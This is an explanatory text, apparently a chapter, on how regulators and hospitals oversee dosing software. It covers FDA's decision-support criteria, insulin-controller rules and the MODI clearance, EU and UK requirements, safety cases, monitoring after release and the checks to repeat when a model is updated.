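A company that wants to sell dosing software often has to satisfy a regulator first, while a hospital can decide for itself to hold back a second dose of vancomycin until the blood levels arrive. Regulators review a product and its evidence in general, so a pharmacist can't tell from their approval that the constructed patient's creatinine is out of date. Approval can mean that someone outside the company examined the test results, and that the company has to report serious harm.

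### When dosing software is a medical device

In the United States, FDA regulates dosing software only if it counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not legally binding. To fall outside the definition, software must meet four conditions:

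1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as the readings from a continuous glucose monitor.
2. It uses medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, such as a laboratory result.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

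FDA gives dozens of examples, and several are close to dosing:

| What the software does | Device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin | No | It warns the doctor about a test result |
| Suggests several intravenous fluids from daily blood tests | No | It offers options |
| Recommends an antidote for patients at high risk of digoxin poisoning | Yes | It gives a specific, time-critical instruction |
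| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient | Yes | The user is not a health professional, and the decision is time-critical |
| Creates a radiotherapy plan from scans | Yes | It analyses images and gives a specific instruction |

The two "No" answers assume that the software also meets the fourth condition.

A vancomycin model for pharmacists could fail several of these conditions. A single creatinine result is ordinary medical information, but FDA sometimes treats repeated measurements as a pattern, such as a series of blood tests for heart damage over 24 hours. A model that calculates clearance from several vancomycin levels might therefore count as a device.

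A model that recommends exactly 1,500 mg every 12 hours might fall under FDA's device rules, because the agency considers that a specific treatment instruction does more than support the clinician. FDA does not intend to enforce those rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That exception suits dosing poorly because more than one dose can be appropriate. At a clearance of 6 litres an hour, for example, any daily dose from 2,400 to 3,600 mg gives an exposure within the target range.

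### What a clinician must be able to review

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians which patients the software is for, which inputs it needs and how they built and tested it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. FDA includes machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, so using a neural network doesn't automatically make the software a device. But clinicians should also be able to understand how the software's logic applied to their patient, which is much harder with a neural network.

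One of FDA's examples is software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. FDA considers it a device because clinicians can't tell exactly which information it used, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation most.

The developer of a vancomycin network could respond by adding a ranking of the inputs, but a ranking can look right even when the dose is almost twice what the patient needs. Recalculating the exposure is a better check of the dose, although it doesn't show how the network chose that dose. FDA does not specify whether either would be enough.

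FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. A noradrenaline dose for a patient in shock clearly falls in this category, but a vancomycin dose due in six hours is harder to place. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that FDA still hasn't explained where the line is.

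The developer has to follow FDA's device rules only if the software counts as a device. Otherwise, the hospital may be the only organisation outside the company that checks it. This gives developers an incentive to design software that falls outside the definition. For example, a company might have its software display three possible doses instead of one, although this wouldn't make the network more accurate.

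### Rules for automated insulin controllers

FDA regulates closed-loop insulin controllers as devices. It sorts devices into three classes, and a new kind of device starts in class III, which has the most demanding approval process. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) records how these controllers moved to class II. Tandem Diabetes Care asked for the change in July 2019 for its Control-IQ system, and FDA agreed that December. The resulting regulation, 21 CFR 862.1356, lists "special controls", or requirements specific to this kind of device.

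Later controllers can use a shorter process, the 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. FDA cleared an updated version, Control-IQ+, this way in April 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026).

As Bagheri and colleagues describe it, Control-IQ predicts glucose with simple linear regression, not a neural network. But the regulation defines a controller by what it does, so a company that used a neural network for the same job would face the same requirements. They include:

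- clinical data from the kinds of people who will use the controller, in realistic situations
- a study showing that users can operate it safely
- an analysis that traces every hazard to a safeguard tested in the final design
- safe operation when incoming data are out of bounds or a connection fails
- a log of dose commands, confirmations, faults, alarms and lost connections
- glucose readings and insulin delivery only from compatible devices that meet FDA's requirements
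- labelling that reports severe hypoglycaemia and other serious events in the clinical study

Omnipod 5 limits insulin delivery to the preprogrammed background rate after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to a record published by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy.

FDA can also require a company to collect data after launch to look for harms too rare to show up in trials. The 2022 text does not set a maximum dose, and it does not require an explanation of each dose or a mathematical proof that the controller will stay within its limits. A company could use any of these as evidence that it has controlled a hazard, but the regulation leaves FDA much of the judgement about what is adequate.

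The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, such as a pump that controls blood pressure. The agency recommends studying how patients' responses vary, planning for sensor faults and showing that any simulated patients are realistic enough for the tests.

### MODI, an insulin app without clinician approval

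DreaMed Diabetes (2026) announced on 28 September that the FDA had cleared MODI, an app that recommends insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes. Users must inject long-acting insulin, with or without rapid-acting insulin, and wear a continuous glucose monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* describes MODI as a prescription app, but no clinician has to choose the initial settings or approve each change. The patient still decides whether to inject the recommended dose.

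MODI analyses a pattern of glucose readings and advises patients, so it fails the first and third conditions for avoiding device regulation, however clearly it explains its doses. According to Innolitics, a physician could approve, reject or change each recommendation from endo.digital, an earlier DreaMed product. With MODI, the software and the patient do most of that reviewing.

FDA cleared MODI through a 510(k), but the company's announcement does not name the comparison device, describe the evidence that FDA reviewed, or give a maximum dose or a limit on how much a dose can change at once. It also doesn't identify the type of algorithm, so it is unclear whether MODI uses a neural network. The comparison device could be Advisor Pro, an earlier DreaMed product that FDA (2021) lists under a regulation for software that recommends insulin adjustments, but the announcement doesn't confirm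 this.

DreaMed Diabetes had reported some results six months earlier in *DreaMed's MODI Dose Guidance Solution (DGS) Demonstrates Glycemic Safety and Improved Control* (2026). In a study at one hospital in Slovenia, participants' HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by an average of 0.38 percentage points, and by 0.88 points in those who started above 8%. Time in the target range rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points among participants who had started below 70%. Clinically significant hypoglycaemia remained low, and the company reported no serious adverse events related to the device.

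These results are encouraging, but the press release does not give the number of participants or mention a control group. People in studies often pay more attention to their diabetes, which can improve their glucose without any help from an app. Some of the larger improvement in people who started above 8% would also be expected by chance, because some of them would have had an unusually high first result, and their next result would tend to be lower even if nothing changed.

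Two other studies won't fully answer these questions. MedPath's *Prospective Evaluation of a Dose Guidance System for People With Diabetes* lists a randomised study of up to 45 people. According to Syfrah, both groups use the dosing system, so the study can't show whether people do better with it than with usual care. Clinical Trials Finder's *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes* describes a 13-week trial of 102 people with no comparison group. The trial had a start date of 25 May 2026 and begins with two weeks of standard treatment, so even someone who joined that day would have finished only three weeks before the company announced the clearance. FDA's review therefore probably didn't include the full results.

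If none of the 102 participants had a severe harm, the true risk over 13 weeks could still be as high as about 3%. Suppose the real risk is 1 in 1,000. The trial would have a 90% chance of finding no cases (0.999¹⁰²), but about 80 cases would occur over the same period among 80,000 users, or about 1% of the more than eight million Americans who, according to the company, inject insulin. Finding rare harms therefore depends largely on monitoring after launch.

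Patients had received automated insulin advice before MODI, which DreaMed calls the first product of its kind. *FDA Clears Phone App for d-Nav Insulin Guidance Service* (Caffrey, 2019) reports that FDA had cleared an app whose maker said it sent individual doses directly to people with type 2 diabetes. DreaMed's narrower claim concerns the use of glucose-monitor data for people who inject either long-acting insulin alone or several kinds of dose a day.

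### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides information for treatment decisions. Most such software is at least class IIa, and it is class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Closed-loop systems are generally class III. For all these classes, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale.

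The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. These requirements fit a vancomycin model that advises a pharmacist better than a closed-loop insulin system, which the user can switch off but can't check dose by dose.

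The act also requires manufacturers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and make the system resilient to errors and faults. It does not define that level with a number. If a company reports only an average error, a notified body should also ask about the largest errors and which patients they are most likely to affect.

Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, the device regulation still applies to dosing software.

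In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the country's own device regulations. Since June 2025, manufacturers there have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after release. In England, NHS standards require a written safety case from the company that makes health software and another from the organisation that uses it.

### How a safety case works

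A safety case sets out a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. The argument matters because good test results may not cover every hazard.

Bagheri and colleagues make two main claims in their case for an insulin controller. The first is that the controller chooses safe doses if its glucose predictions are accurate. The second is that the predictions are good enough, which they propose to measure partly by the average error. A small average error doesn't quite meet the first claim's condition, because it can include a few large errors, and the controller could give a dangerous dose after any of those.

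Their list of requirements also probably contains a mistake. It calls for the controller to infuse additional insulin while glucose is below its target, when it should do the opposite. An engineer could prove that a network meets this requirement, but that network would be dangerous. Clinicians therefore need to review the requirements as well as the evidence.

A hospital might claim that its vancomycin model causes no more harmful overexposure than its current protocol in adults on general wards who are not on dialysis. The table shows part of the case for this claim.

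| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The kidney results are recent | The software rejects any creatinine more than 12 hours old | The record shows when the laboratory reported the result, not when the nurse took the blood |
| The dose fits the patient's clearance | Plausibility tests and an independent calculation for every dose | Clearance has changed since the last blood test |
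| Staff notice dangerous doses | They caught most of the wrong doses added to a training copy | They are less alert during a busy night shift |
| Staff find remaining errors early | Audits show that nurses take blood levels on time | Levels are often late at weekends |

The argument is that an overdose would usually require more than one safeguard to fail. If the example patient's creatinine result is 22 hours old, the software rejects it, so nobody receives a dose based on it. If her clearance falls just after a new test, her blood levels should reveal the problem.

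Safeguards against dosing errors can fail together. If the ward is short of staff, nurses may take blood late and pharmacists may check doses less carefully. Suppose each of two safeguards misses 10% of errors. Together they would miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they missed exactly the same errors. A good safety case identifies shared causes of failure and includes evidence about them.

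### What to monitor after release

The safety case gives the hospital a list of things to monitor, because each item in the last column of the table could become true later. A hypothetical plan for the vancomycin model might look like this:

| What to count | How often | When to suspend the model |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that broke a hard limit but reached a patient | Immediately | After one case, until staff find the cause |
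| Serious harm possibly linked to a dose | Immediately | After one case, if the model may have caused it and could do so again |
| Recommendations that staff changed, and cases the model declined | Weekly | After a sudden change that nobody can explain |
| Late or missing blood levels | Weekly | When so many are missing that overdoses could go unnoticed |
| Exposures above and below the target range | Monthly | When 18 or more patients in 100 are above the range |

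The last threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. Suppose 10% of patients are normally above the range and the hospital measures 100 patients a month. Even if nothing has changed, the chance that 18 or more will be above the range is about 1% in any month, or 11% in a year. If the true rate doubles to 20%, the hospital has about a 73% chance of reaching 18 in the first month and 93% within two. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but leave more patients at risk before anyone acted.

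This method works poorly for small groups. If only five patients a month have rapidly falling kidney function, a doubling in the share who are overexposed, from 10% to 20%, means one overexposed patient a month instead of one every two months. Nobody could spot that change quickly from the totals. It would be better for a pharmacist to review every such case.

The hospital also has to measure patients' drug levels consistently. If doctors order blood tests mainly for people they are worried about, the model will look worse than it is. If they later start testing everyone, the results will seem to improve although the doses haven't changed. A log of each recommendation should include the inputs, the model version, the dose the patient received and the reason for any difference, so investigators can tell a bad recommendation from a typing error or a missed test.

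Serious cases must also go to the regulator. In the United States, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, while the EU allows 15 days for most serious incidents and less for deaths. These are maximum deadlines. A hospital shouldn't wait for an official response before it suspends a model, but it needs a replacement ready. Going back to a vancomycin protocol is fairly simple, but replacing an insulin controller is harder because thousands of people may rely on it at home.

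### When an update reopens the earlier checks

A company that wants to retrain its model every year without applying to FDA each time can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the company will test them and what risks they could create. FDA (2026) lists such a plan for the iLet ACE insulin pump, which the agency cleared in April 2026. That clearance covers the pump, but not the separate software that chooses the doses.

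A plan for the vancomycin model might allow retraining on newer records from the same hospitals, as long as the inputs and target range stay the same. It could rule out any new version that fails a plausibility test or does worse in patients with failing kidneys. A model for children would fall outside the plan and need its own evidence.

Even when a company doesn't need new permission, the hospital should repeat the checks that the change could affect:

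| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network with the same inputs | Plausibility tests, any proofs, prediction intervals and a comparison with the old version's doses |
| New input | All of the above, plus tests with missing and incorrect values |
| New patient group | Clinical evidence, dose limits and prediction intervals for that group |
| New layout of the approval screen | Tests of how often staff catch wrong doses |
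| New laboratory method for creatinine | Input ranges and prediction errors, although the network is unchanged |

Comparing the two versions on old records is quick, but the average difference doesn't show whether the dose changed a lot for a few patients. If the versions recommend the same dose for 988 of 1,000 past patients and differ by 500 mg for the other 12, the average difference is only 6 mg. Pharmacists should look at those 12 patients individually.

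If the hospital installs the update between the hypothetical patient's first and second doses, a change in her recommended dose could come from her new kidney results or from the new network. Running the old and new versions on her current record would show which. If the recommended doses differ, the pharmacist should work out the dose from her blood levels before the nurse gives it.
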